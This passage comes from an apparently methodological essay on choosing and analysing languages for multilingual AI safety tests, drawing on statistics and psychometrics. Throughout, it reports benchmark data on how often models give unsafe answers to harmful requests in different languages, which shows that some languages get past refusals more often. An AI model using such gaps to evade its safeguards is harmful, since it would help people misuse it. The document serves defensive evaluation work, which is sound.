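The convenience sample overstated accuracy by 26 to 50 points. MaxMin came within 4 points of the true average for every model, and MaxSum was always below that average, so it gives a cautious estimate. Random draws also came close, although single draws typically varied by 2 to 4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from abandoning the convenience sample, and less from the choice of algorithm. Results were similar for translation into English from 89 languages in Latin script, where the convenience sample averaged 46.6 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 31.5 for MaxMin and 32.7 for the whole frame.

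These older models did no better than guessing in the average language, so the gap should be smaller for a current model that handles more languages. Also, no one has shown that grammar predicts refusals. But a tester can replace the Grambank distances, because the algorithms work with any measure of difference between languages, such as geographic distance or the amount of text on the web.

The frame, or list of languages to sample from, also needs to be chosen carefully. When MaxSum was used to find the best addition to three existing datasets, it selected Tariana, which is spoken in a remote part of northwestern Brazil. Few people are likely to write to a chatbot in Tariana, and Ploeger and colleagues advise narrowing the frame to languages with real needs and available annotators. Both algorithms also return the same languages every time, which makes their selections easy to reproduce.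 But the languages they leave out have no chance of selection, so the selection method gives no basis for calculating a margin of error.

### A grid of 24 languages

Safety testers usually want to know how results vary with resource tier and script, and a stratified sample can cover both. The grid below crosses three resource tiers with two kinds of script, with four languages in each cell. English is the reference language and is not part of the grid.

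| Resource tier | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| High | Czech, German, Italian, Vietnamese | Chinese, Farsi, Japanese, Russian |
| Medium | Hungarian, Indonesian, Serbian, Swedish | Arabic, Greek, Korean, Thai |
| Low | Irish, Javanese, Maltese, Swahili | Amharic, Bengali, Kazakh, Tamil |

The tiers mostly follow Deng and colleagues' Common Crawl cut-offs. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) assigned the tiers for Czech, Hungarian and Serbian on the same basis. The tiers for Amharic, Kazakh and Maltese come from *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026), which used a different rule, that a language make up less than 0.05% of the web collection C4. Irish is in Joshi and colleagues' class 2.

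The cell for high-tier languages with non-Latin scripts is hard to fill, because only Russian, Chinese and Japanese qualify among the ten high-tier languages in Deng and colleagues' pilot. Farsi, from the medium tier, fills the fourth place here, so an analyst should check whether the conclusions change without it.

No cell contains two languages from the same branch of a family, and no branch appears more than three times in the grid. The 24 languages come from 12 families, although ten of the languages are Indo-European. Some related languages, such as Arabic and Maltese, are in different cells, so the cells are not fully independent. These pairs are also useful, because two related languages in different scripts make a closer comparison than two unrelated ones.

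These languages are an example, chosen to include all nine non-English languages of MultiJail so that a tester can reuse its translations. To get a probability sample, a tester would list every eligible language in each cell and draw four at random, redrawing the set whenever two are too closely related. The grid has no language of the Americas and none from class 0, so a tester would need to add another stratum to make claims about those languages.

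With every cell filled, an analyst can compare scripts within a tier and tiers within a script. If m(t, s) is the average unsafe response rate in tier t and script group s, the effect of script in that tier is

m(t, other) − m(t, Latin)

If this difference varies between tiers, script and resource level interact, and no single figure describes the effect of script. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) used a crossed design of this kind to study which languages work best for the examples in a prompt. Script and resource level each had an effect, with no sign of an interaction.

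Results from another capability test suggest that script should be treated as a separate factor when choosing languages. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which measures how well AI agents carry out tasks, languages in non-Latin scripts scored lowest, even well-resourced ones such as Mandarin. In many of the failures examined, the agent had searched for a name in only one script. These incomplete searches explained roughly half of the gap to Spanish and Indonesian. Search errors are not safety failures, so the size of any effect of script on refusals still needs to be measured.

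### MultiJail in the grid

MultiJail's nine non-English languages fill only five of the six cells. The figures are ChatGPT's unsafe response rates for plain requests, in percent.

| Resource tier | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| High | Italian 2.9, Vietnamese 7.9 | Chinese 2.2 |
| Medium | none | Arabic 6.0, Korean 9.8, Thai 18.1 |
| Low | Javanese 8.6, Swahili 7.9 | Bengali 28.3 |

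The medium tier has no language in Latin script. Its average of 11.3% is higher than the high tier's 4.3%, which may be because its languages have less text, because they use other scripts, or both. The data can't separate these explanations. The effect of script can be estimated in the high and low tiers, but there is little support for assuming that it is the same in the medium tier. For ChatGPT, the estimates are about −3 percentage points in the high tier and +20 in the low tier, and each depends on a single non-Latin language.

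In the grid, the well-known threefold difference between the high and low tiers varies by script. ChatGPT's rate rises only from 5.4% in the high tier to 8.3% in the low tier among languages in Latin script, but almost thirteenfold in the other scripts, from Chinese to Bengali. GPT-4's rate rises more evenly, from 3.7% to 8.9% in Latin script and from 3.5% to 12.7% in the others. For GPT-4, at least, script alone does not seem to explain the difference between tiers.

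The larger pilot by Deng and colleagues has a similar weakness. Seven of its ten high-tier languages use Latin script, compared with only two in the medium tier and two in the low tier. Seven of the ten low-tier languages are from South Asia. The steep rise in the unsafe response rate across the tiers could therefore partly reflect script or region.

Adding Hungarian, Indonesian, Serbian and Swedish to MultiJail would fill the empty cell, and the results might be surprising. Ning and colleagues tested 12 languages and calculated vulnerability scores, with higher scores meaning less safe. Hungarian had the worst score for both GPT-4o (30.5) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28.3). Claude scored only 5.9 for Thai and 7.0 for Arabic, which are also medium-tier languages. Some of the prompts were written separately for each language, so differences between prompts may explain part of the spread. Even so,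 a tester who assumed Thai and Arabic were typical of the tier would have greatly underestimated Claude's score for Hungarian.

### How many languages for each stratum

Equal allocation, with the same number of languages in every cell, is best for comparing cells. With four languages per cell, it can also reveal some unexpected variation within a cell, which would be impossible with only one.

Proportional allocation gives larger strata more of the sample, but the result depends on whether size is measured in languages or speakers. The next table divides 24 languages among three tiers each way, using the counts for Joshi and colleagues' classes. Classes 5 and 4 form the high tier, class 3 the medium tier and the rest the low tier.

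| Allocation | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| In proportion to languages | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| In proportion to speakers | 13 | 4 | 7 |
| In proportion to speakers × spread | 7 | 3 | 14 |

Allocating the sample by number of languages suits an unweighted claim, but it leaves no room for well-resourced languages because 98% of the languages are in the low tier. Allocating it by number of speakers suits a speaker-weighted claim, and the sample should then always include the most widely spoken languages. The grid above omits Spanish, French and Hindi, which would be a serious gap for a speaker-weighted claim.

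Risk-based allocation puts more languages where failures are more likely, more harmful or less predictable. For unpredictability there is a standard formula, Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

nₕ = n · WₕSₕ / Σₖ WₖSₖ

Stratum h receives nₕ of the n languages. Wₕ is its weight in the claim, and Sₕ is the standard deviation of the unsafe response rate among its languages. The last row of the table uses speakers as weights and the spread of ChatGPT's rates on MultiJail as Sₕ. That spread is 3.1 points in the high tier, 6.2 in the medium tier and 11.5 in the low tier. More than half of the sample goes to the low tier because results vary most there. The calculation is rough because each spread comes from three languages and the two tier schemes do not match. A small pilot could supply better numbers.

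To support a claim about the worst language, a tester would concentrate on strata where they expect high failure rates. The unadjusted average of such a sample will overstate the average rate in the target population, so the tester has to weight each stratum by its true share of that population before reporting an average.

### Problems with the strata

The quality of a stratified sample depends on its categories, and researchers disagree on how to define resource tiers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analyzed 150 papers on "low-resource" languages and found no agreed meaning of the term. Most papers pointed to a lack of data, but they differed on whether the missing data were labeled, unlabeled or of good quality. Others used the term for a shortage of speakers, experts, software or money.

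Languages in the same class can also differ greatly. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, are both in class 1. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and institutional support. Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, but has better digital support. A model might fail a safety test in the two languages for different reasons.

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) distinguishes between scarcity of data, scarcity of tests, and scarcity of institutions that could build tests. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers and now has several safety datasets, but researchers still commonly call it low-resource because it has little text online. Data scarcity seems the most relevant of the three for predicting a model's behavior, since the model learns from that data. The other two matter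 more for deciding where a new test would add the most information.

A language's resource tier can change. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) gives Arabic as an example of a language that may no longer be low-resourced. A careful tester will therefore record the date and source of each tier, along with the measurement behind it, such as the language's share of Common Crawl. An analyst can then replace the tiers with that measurement and check whether the result depends on the cut-offs between tiers.

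A language can also have more than one script. People write Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters, and Punjabi in an Indic script and the Arabic one. Many people also type languages such as Bengali or Hindi in Latin letters. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety test for Bengali in different written forms, points out that earlier tests generally treated Bengali as a single language. It therefore makes sense to sample pairs of a language and a script. Testing Serbian in both scripts would also measure the effect of script without changing the language.

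Dialects and mixed language don't fit into any cell of the grid. Many people in Singapore speak Singlish, which combines English, Malay, Hokkien and Tamil within single sentences, and millions of people in South Asia mix Hindi and English online. In one dataset in Mustafa and Wu's review, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian. Adding a stratum for every dialect would make the grid unmanageable. It is easier to rewrite the same prompts in colloquial, mixed and romanized forms for a few of the sampled languages, and report how the results differ from those for the standard form.

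### Coverage in existing tests and an industry proposal

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 multilingual and related benchmarks (standardized tests), 27 for safety and ten for capability. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten capability benchmarks. Research on how models represent refusal internally also includes few low-resource languages. The languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indigenous languages of the Americas, are largely missing from safety testing.

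Capability researchers have collected data in many of these languages, so a lack of speakers or text can't be the only reason for the shortage of safety tests. Safety testers could recruit from the same research communities.

The review also gave 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks a score of zero for dialects and mixed language. That count is less certain because agreement on this score was low (a kappa of 0.21) when a second reviewer independently scored 12 of the 37 benchmarks. The team then tightened the definitions and rescored.

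In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a way to divide limited testing effort among languages. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) concerns AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with serious cyberattacks. It suggests three coverage tiers, which describe how much testing a language gets rather than how many resources it has. High-priority languages would get full coverage, additional languages would get basic coverage, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety floor and some targeted research. Developers would choose languages by number of speakers, family, script, resources, regional threats and how likely attackers are to exploit weak coverage.

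Some of these criteria conflict. Choosing languages by number of speakers and available resources favors those in which models are already relatively safe, while an attacker would look for languages in which they are less safe. The brief partly resolves this by recommending broader coverage in tests against deliberate misuse. It also recommends breaking results down by language, by dialect or script where relevant, and by type of harm, which would let other researchers put them into a grid like the one above.

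The brief does not name the languages in each tier, specify how many there should be or define the safety floor, so a developer could satisfy it by testing a dozen languages or a hundred. The floor could be checked by drawing a few low-resource languages at random for each new model and publishing the results along with the list they were drawn from. Developers could not then prepare for particular languages, and over several releases the tests would cover much of the list.

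## Statistical inference from tested to untested languages

Testers who choose languages at random can calculate a margin of error from the random selection itself, which statisticians call design-based inference. Without random selection, calculating one requires assuming something about how unsafe response rates vary between languages, an approach called model-based inference.

### Random selection or an assumed distribution

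*Alternative Model-Based and Design-Based Frameworks for Inference From Samples to Populations* (Sterba, 2009) traces the design-based approach to Jerzy Neyman and the model-based approach to Ronald Fisher. In Neyman's approach, each language on the list has a fixed unsafe response rate, and only the selection of languages is random. Because the tester knows the selection probabilities, they can calculate a margin of error with few assumptions about the rates. But the conclusion covers only languages that could have been selected.

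Fisher wanted a method that would also work for data not sampled at random. The analyst models how the rates arise and assumes a probability distribution for whatever the model leaves unexplained. The analyst treats the tested languages as a few of the infinitely many cases the model could produce, and draws a conclusion about that hypothetical population. The analyst also adds to the model anything about the selection of languages that could distort the result, such as strata or groups of related languages. Sterba notes that psychologists often neglect this step, although 76% of the observational studies in the 2006 issues of four psychology journals used nonrandom samples.

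If a tester draws 12 languages at random from a list of 130, the result is therefore evidence about the average of those 130. Otherwise, it is evidence about languages that resemble the 12 in the way the model assumes, and the tester has to defend that resemblance. *Readability of U.S. food handler training materials* states such an assumption openly. It analyzes 14 study guides that were not randomly sampled and treats them as products of the way US health authorities draft such texts. It says this requires exchangeability, meaning that the 14 must not differ systematically from other guides that the same process produces. Multilingual safety tests rarely include a statement like that.

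### More prompts do not replace more languages

A large number of responses can make a multilingual test seem more precise than it is. ChatGPT responded to MultiJail's 315 prompts in nine languages other than English, and 10.2% of the 2,835 responses were unsafe. An analyst who treated the responses as independent would calculate a 95% interval of 9.1% to 11.3%. That interval is reasonable for new prompts of the same kind in the same nine languages, but it is far too narrow for languages in general, because the unsafe rates in those nine ranged from 2% to 28%.

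With L languages and n prompts in each, the variance of the average rate has two parts:

Var(r̄) = b²/L + w²/(L·n)

Here b is the standard deviation of the true rates between languages, and w² is the average variance of a single response, which produces the prompt noise. More prompts per language reduce only the prompt noise, while more languages reduce both sources of error. On MultiJail, b is about 8 percentage points for ChatGPT, and prompt noise gives each language's rate a standard error of about 1.6 points. The standard error of the average is 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of 3.9% to 16.5% if the nine languages can be treated as a random sample. Unlimited prompts in the same languages would barely change the standard error of the average, but nine more languages with the same spread would reduce it to 1.9 points.

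The psychologist Herbert Clark criticized a similar mistake in 1973 and called it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Experimenters who compared, say, two kinds of words treated their participants as a sample of people but treated their few dozen words as if no others existed. They modeled words as a fixed effect, which limits the conclusion to the words tested. They needed a random effect, which treats those words as a sample from a larger set. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for variation only between people or only between words produced at least ten times the intended number of false positives.

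In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the criticism to stimuli, tasks and research sites. He argues that psychologists routinely model differences between people but seldom model differences between the other things they generalize over, so their statistics don't support their broad verbal conclusions. A claim about "low-resource languages" has the same fault if it treats Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as the whole category.

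One reply to Clark, which Schuurman (2011) summarizes, is that carefully matching the items in each condition greatly reduces the bias. Translating the same prompts into every language is a form of matching. It makes comparisons between the tested languages fairer, but it can't make up for languages missing from the test.

*From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) measured both kinds of variation in capability tests. On a question-answering test in 12 languages, the scores of four models had standard deviations of 5 to 12 points between languages. Within a language, resampling the questions and the models' answers produced average standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.5 points.

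Sälevä and colleagues also showed how this can undermine a comparison of models. They compared two versions of the model Glot500 on finding names in text, using 61 datasets, and the scores differed by 2 points. With the datasets held fixed, the difference was about four times its standard error. When they repeatedly drew ten of the 61 datasets at random, the difference was only 1.35 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance. Part of the drop comes from using ten datasets instead of 61, but many safety tests use no more than ten.

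### A stratified average and its empty strata

If a tester draws languages at random within strata, the estimated average and its variance are

r̂ = Σₕ Wₕ r̄ₕ

Var(r̂) = Σₕ Wₕ² (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) Sₕ²/nₕ

Stratum h contains Nₕ languages, and the tester drew nₕ of them. The rates for the drawn languages have mean r̄ₕ and standard deviation Sₕ. For an unweighted claim, Wₕ is the stratum's share of the languages on the list. The factor (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) is zero when the tester has covered every language in the stratum, because there are no untested languages left to extrapolate to.

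Suppose a tester draws eight languages from each tier of a list that has 20 high-tier, 30 medium-tier and 50 low-tier languages. If the tiers' averages and spreads match ChatGPT's on MultiJail, the estimated average across the list is 11.7%, with a standard error of 2 points and a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 16%. The low tier accounts for 91% of the variance because it is the largest tier and its rates vary most.

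Neither formula works for an empty stratum. The tester has no average to put into the first, and the second divides by zero. A stratum with a single language has an average but no standard deviation. Chinese and Bengali are each alone in their stratum when MultiJail's languages are sorted by tier and script. *The potential for citizen science to produce reliable and useful information* gives the underlying reason in the context of ecological surveys, which is that the possibility of selection links sampled units to unsampled ones.

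Without that link, the tester knows only that the missing rate lies between 0% and 100%. Suppose a test covers Joshi and colleagues' classes 1 to 5, but not class 0, and finds a speaker-weighted average rate of 5%. Class 0 has about 1.0 billion of the 7.5 billion speakers in their table, so the overall average could be anything from 4.3% to 17.7%. If the unweighted average for the tested classes is also 5%, the overall unweighted average could be anything from 0.6% to 89%, because class 0 has 88% of the languages.

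Analysts can get a narrower range by merging the empty stratum with a neighboring one, for example class 0 with class 1. The result depends on the assumption that the two classes have similar rates, so the inference is model-based even if the rest of the sample was drawn at random.

### The typical language and the next language

Analysts give each language a random effect to estimate how far a single new language may lie from the average, because even a precise average does not show this. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) did this for capability tests in 63 languages and found that, after allowing for differences between models and between tests, languages typically deviated from the average by 8 points on knowledge questions and 9 on reasoning. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) adds a random effect for each question, because responses to the same question are not independent.

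A bell curve fits poorly to unsafe response rates near zero, because it would give some languages a negative rate. A common solution, which Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, use for mathematics problems, is to work with log-odds:

ln[ rₗ / (1 − rₗ) ] = μ + uₗ, with uₗ ~ N(0, σ²)

The unsafe response rate in language l is rₗ, the log-odds of an unsafe response in the typical language is μ, and language l's deviation from μ is uₗ, which is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

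Suppose a tester has results for 12 languages, with a typical rate of 4% (−3.18 in log-odds) and a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. A language one standard deviation above the typical rate has a rate of 10%, and a language one standard deviation below it has a rate of 1.5%. This much spread is realistic. On MultiJail, the standard deviation across the nine languages was about 0.9 for ChatGPT and 0.6 for GPT-4, though these figures include some prompt noise, which the example ignores.

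The tester can now calculate two intervals on the log-odds scale and convert them back to percentages:

confidence interval for the typical rate: μ ± t · σ/√L

prediction interval for one new language: μ ± t · σ · √(1 + 1/L)

The multiplier t is 2.20 for 12 languages and falls toward 1.96 as the number of languages grows. In the next table, the typical rate and the spread are assumed to stay the same.

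| Languages tested | 95% confidence interval for the typical rate | 95% prediction interval for one new language |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.2% to 7.3% | 0.4% to 29% |
| 24 | 2.7% to 6.0% | 0.5% to 26% |
| 100 | 3.3% to 4.8% | 0.6% to 23% |

Testing more languages keeps narrowing the confidence interval but hardly narrows the prediction interval, because most of the prediction interval's width comes from real differences between languages. A developer who reports a rate of "4%, with a 95% interval of 2.2% to 7.3%" could easily leave readers thinking that nearly all languages fall in that range, when about half fall outside it in this example.

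"Typical" here means the median language. The average over languages is higher, about 5.9%, because a few languages with high rates raise it. Converting μ to a percentage gives the median, so a tester who wants the average, or a speaker-weighted average, needs to calculate it separately.

The spread is also uncertain. If 12 tested languages have a standard deviation of 1, the true standard deviation across all languages could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.7. The multiplier t allows for this, but only if the deviations follow a bell curve. A tester can't check that assumption well with so few languages, and the ends of the prediction interval depend on it most.

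### Bounds that need no bell curve

A tester can avoid assuming a bell curve by counting failures. Say that a language fails if its unsafe response rate is above some limit fixed in advance, and that a share π of the population fails. If the tester draws n languages at random from a large population, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this chance to α, usually 5%, and solving for π gives the largest share of failures that is still compatible with a clean result:

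π = 1 − α^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. Similarly, if none of 10 randomly drawn languages fails, up to 26% of the languages in the population may still fail, at 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* describes a quick approximation, the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/n, where n is the number of languages tested.

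Another bound follows if an untested language is exchangeable with the n tested ones, meaning that nothing distinguishes it from them in advance. Each of the n + 1 languages is then equally likely to have the highest rate, so the untested language is worse than every tested one with probability 1/(n + 1), or less if there are ties.

| Languages tested | Share that may still fail if none of these did | Chance that one new language is worse than all of these |
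|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | at most 9.1% |
| 20 | 14% | at most 4.8% |
| 59 | 5% | at most 1.7% |
| 299 | 1% | at most 0.3% |

If a tester finds one failure instead of none, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 26% to 39% for 10 tested languages, and from 5% to about 8% for 59. The limit is lower when the full list of languages is short. If a tester draws 59 languages from a list of 100 and none fails, at most three of the other 41 are likely to fail.

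Sampling noise from the prompts also affects these bounds. A language with no unsafe responses to 50 prompts could still have a true rate as high as 5.8%, by the same formula with prompts in place of languages. A tester who wants to make claims about true rates has to use enough prompts or set the pass mark below the limit. A few hundred prompts per language help with this, but they can't replace testing more languages.

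The exchangeability bound is less reassuring about the worst language than the small percentages in the table suggest, because those percentages apply to one new language at a time. Suppose a model handles 200 languages and a tester has covered 24 of them. If all 200 are exchangeable and there are no ties, the probability that the worst language is among the 176 untested ones is 176/200, or 88%. Neither bound limits how bad that language could be, so the model's rate of unsafe responses in it could be just above the highest tested rate or close to 100%.

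### When exchangeability fails

Random selection guarantees that tested and untested languages are exchangeable, but testers have good reason to doubt this when they use a convenience sample. Languages with more data are easier to include in a test, and models have also learned more from them. The amount of data therefore affects both which languages are tested and, probably, the results.

Sterba's simulations show when an analyst can correct this. Selecting cases by a property related to the outcome distorted the estimates if the model left that property out, but not if the model included it. If testers favored languages with a lot of web text, an analyst could include the amount of web text in the model and assume exchangeability only among languages with similar amounts. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* calls this assumption conditional independence and notes that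 the data can't confirm it, because some unmeasured property may influence both the selection and the outcome.

The adjustment also needs some tested languages that resemble the untested ones. If a test includes no languages with very little web text, the model has to extend a trend beyond the data, and the trend may not continue.

Galton's problem is a separate difficulty, and its cost can be calculated. If the languages come in groups of m relatives, and the rates within a group have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth about

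L / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent languages. With 24 languages in six groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than ten. Even weak correlations matter in large groups. In one of Sterba's simulations, a correlation of 0.15 within groups made the standard error 55% too small when the analysis ignored the grouping.

The bound on the failure rate weakens in the same way. If 24 independent languages all pass, the upper bound is 12%. If those languages instead form six groups of relatives that always pass or fail together, the tester has only six independent observations, and up to 39% of such groups could fail.

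Galton's problem is less serious when the tested languages are a simple random draw from a fixed list. The randomness comes from the draw, so the margin of error for the list's average is valid even if many languages on the list are related. The problem becomes serious when the tester picks whole families at once or wants to generalize to languages outside the list.

The distribution may also have two humps. Suppose 85% of languages have rates close to 2%, and the other 15% have rates close to 40%. This could happen if refusals carry over well until a model's grasp of a language drops below some threshold, and then fail abruptly. A random sample of 12 languages has a 14% chance of missing the unsafe group. If it does, and the rates in the safe group have a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds, the tester would calculate a prediction interval of about 0.8% to 4.9%, which would look convincing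 but be wrong for 15% of all languages. The failure bound doesn't depend on the distribution's shape. With no failures among 12 languages, the upper bound on the share of languages that fail is 22%, which is above the true 15%.

A sample that includes the unsafe group can also mislead. With ten languages at 2% and two at 40%, the bell-curve model puts the typical rate at 3.5%, which no language has. The prediction interval, from about 0.2% to 45%, covers both groups, but the model wrongly implies that many languages have rates in between. Plotting the individual rates would show the two separate groups.

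*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), a study of capability scores, found some departures from a normal distribution in its data, but its rankings of models and languages stayed highly consistent without the outliers. This consistency is reassuring for rankings but much less so for safety, where the outliers may be the languages that matter most.

The original sample can't confirm exchangeability, but a tester can check it with a few new languages. Suppose 20 languages were chosen for convenience, and the tester draws five more at random from the rest of the list. If all 25 are exchangeable, the probability that the two highest failure rates both belong to new languages is only 1 in 30. Such a result would be strong evidence that the original 20 were unusually safe. A reassuring result would be weaker evidence, since five languages could easily miss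 a small unsafe group.

### Partial pooling and the outliers

Testers often have only a few prompts in some languages, so those languages' rates are noisy. An analyst could take each rate at face value, or ignore the differences and give every language the overall average. Partial pooling is a compromise that follows from the random-effects model. The estimate for a language, in log-odds, is

k · (its own result) + (1 − k) · μ, with k = σ²/(σ² + s²)

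The noise in the language's own result has variance s². With many prompts, s² is small, k is close to 1, and the estimate stays close to the observed rate. With few prompts, the estimate moves toward the typical language's rate. It moves further if σ is small, because under the model an unusual result is then more likely to be noise.

Suppose the typical rate of unsafe responses is 4%, and one language has 6 unsafe responses to 20 prompts, or 30%. Partial pooling lowers the estimate for that language to about 22% if σ is 1, and to 12% if σ is 0.5. With 315 prompts and the same 30% observed rate, the estimate would be 29% if σ is 1.

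Partial pooling often improves the estimates. If 200 languages all had a true rate of 4% and the tester used 20 prompts in each, there would be a 77% chance that at least one language had a measured rate of 20% or more, and that high rate would be noise. Partial pooling reduces the error on average when the languages follow the assumed distribution.

But partial pooling improves accuracy on average across languages, and its estimates for exceptional languages can be less accurate. If safeguards have failed in one language, the model treats that result partly as noise and moves the estimate toward those for the other languages. Languages with few speakers are likely to have fewer test prompts, so their estimates move most. If the languages form two groups, one safe and one unsafe, partial pooling moves an unsafe language's estimate toward a middle value that is wrong for both groups. This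 may matter little for a speaker-weighted average, but it hides the evidence a tester most needs to support a claim about the worst language.

Testers can reduce the error from pooling by pooling only languages in the same tier, or by assuming a distribution with heavier tails, which pulls extreme results less toward the average. If 20 prompts in a language give an alarming rate, the best response is probably to run several hundred more in that language. Until then, the tester should publish the raw rate and the number of prompts next to the pooled estimate.

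Partial pooling has the most effect on the estimate for an untested language. The language has no result of its own, so k is zero and the estimate is the typical rate. In the example with 12 languages, every untested language would get an estimate of 4%. On a map or dashboard, these estimates would look just like measurements, so they need the prediction interval of 0.4% to 29% beside them, or a clear mark that nobody has tested the language.

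### Conclusions that survive nonrandom selection

If the tester did not draw the languages at random, the measured rates are still valid for the languages tested, with intervals that reflect prompt noise. A failure in any of these languages refutes the claim that even the worst language passes, however the tester chose them. The highest rate in the whole population is also at least as high as the highest true rate among the tested languages.

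The tester can also bound an average by arithmetic alone. If the tested languages carry 60% of the weight in a speaker-weighted claim and average 3%, the overall average lies between 1.8% and 41.8%. This range requires no assumption about how the tested languages were selected, but it would be too wide to be useful for an unweighted claim over thousands of languages.

The failure bound does not apply to languages chosen for convenience. Ten such languages without a failure do not show that at most 26% of languages fail, because the formula assumes that any language could have been drawn. Prediction intervals and the 1/(n + 1) bound still hold, but only on the assumption that the tested and untested languages are exchangeable, perhaps after adjusting for properties such as tier.

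A tester should check the direction of a convenience sample's error for the model in question rather than assume it. With the models of 2023, such a sample probably erred in a known direction, because it favored languages that the models handled well. This is less certain now that Zhang and colleagues have found newer models that fail most often in English.

A relationship between variables can sometimes generalize beyond a sample even when the sample's average does not. *Aiming for a representative sample*, a study of how to choose hospitals for research, predicted each hospital's use of blood products from its type and number of beds. It notes that a model fitted to an unrepresentative sample may still be representative. Similarly, the relationship between unsafe response rates and the amount of web text in a language might be the same for tested and untested languages, even if the tested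 ones have far more text. The tester would need evidence for that, ideally from languages with very little text.

A tester can also improve a convenience sample by adding randomly chosen languages. Sterba recommends a hybrid method that fits a model to a random sample, so that the sampling design protects against some of the model's errors. A tester with 20 well-chosen languages could add ten drawn at random from the rest of the list. If none of the ten failed, the tester could say with 95% confidence that no more than 26% of the languages outside the original 20 fail. This bound is loose, but it would not depend on how the original 20 were chosen.

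## Whether a safety score means the same thing in every language

The intervals and bounds above treat an unsafe response rate of 5% as meaning the same thing in every language. It may not if a translator has made a plainly criminal request vague, or if an LLM judge misses harmful answers in a language it reads poorly. Psychologists face the same problem when they translate a questionnaire and compare countries, and Wu, Li and Zumbo warn against assuming that the scores are comparable without evidence.

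### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, writes this as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the test result, w is the trait the test should measure, v is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the results. If we know the trait, the group adds no information about the result. In a safety test, w is the model's real tendency to answer harmfully in a language, and v is the language. If a model is equally safe in Thai and Italian, an invariant test should give similar results in both.

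Meredith warns that a test invariant between men and women may not be invariant once researchers also divide people by age. Similarly, invariance among ten tested languages does not establish invariance for an eleventh, or for dialects of the ten.

Psychologists usually check invariance in stages, using a model of this form:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The loading is the effect of the trait on the item. The intercept is the expected score of someone with an average level of the trait. Each level of invariance in the table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

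| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | The structure of the trait, but not scores |
| Metric | The loadings | Relationships and changes |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average scores |

Steenkamp and Baumgartner (1998) proposed a sequence of tests for these levels and tried it on consumers' attitudes to foreign products in Belgium, Great Britain and Greece. *Testing measurement invariance across groups* (Milfont and Fischer, 2010) explains the steps. The researcher lets the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then forces the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts. If a restriction makes the model fit clearly worse, the test fails at that level.

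Configural invariance would fail if a safety test's results reflected refusal in English but mostly comprehension in Bengali, as they probably did for Vicuna. Metric invariance can hold without scalar invariance. If a judge wrongly added 3 percentage points to every model's unsafe response rate in Thai, a developer could still check whether new safety training lowered the rate as much in Thai as in English. But a higher rate in Thai would not show that the model is less safe there, because, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* points out, metric invariance does not guarantee that the groups share a scale. Anyone who ranks languages by unsafe response rate assumes scalar invariance.

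Statistics can't settle whether the trait exists in every group. Milfont and Fischer call this question functional equivalence and leave it to expert judgment. For example, a US Social Security number has no close equivalent in some countries, so even a perfect translation of a request for one may not test the same kind of harm.

Full invariance is rare when there are many groups, and psychologists commonly relax it in two ways. With partial invariance, they let a few problem items differ between groups and compare the groups on the rest. With the alignment method, they start from the configural model and choose the group averages that minimize the overall differences in loadings and intercepts, favoring a few large differences over many small ones. *The maximum likelihood alignment approach to testing for approximate measurement invariance* (Byrne and van de Vijver, 2017) applies the alignment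 method across cultures, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* describes its use on a health questionnaire. Both approaches depend on most items working the same way in every group.

### Differential item functioning and anchors

A tester has to identify the right items before relaxing invariance for them. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder in one group than in another for test-takers of equal ability. In a safety test, the items are prompts, the test-takers are models, and a hard prompt is one that models often answer unsafely.

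The difficulty is that nobody can observe equal ability directly. Suppose the log-odds of a safe answer are 1 unit lower in Thai than in English for every prompt. The models may be less safe in Thai, or every Thai prompt may be harder, and the data fit both explanations equally well. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) covers the general case. If μ is the average ability of a group, aⱼ is how strongly item j depends on ability, and dⱼ is the item's shift in that group, then for any constant c the replacement

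μ → μ + c, dⱼ → dⱼ − aⱼc

leaves the probability of the data unchanged.

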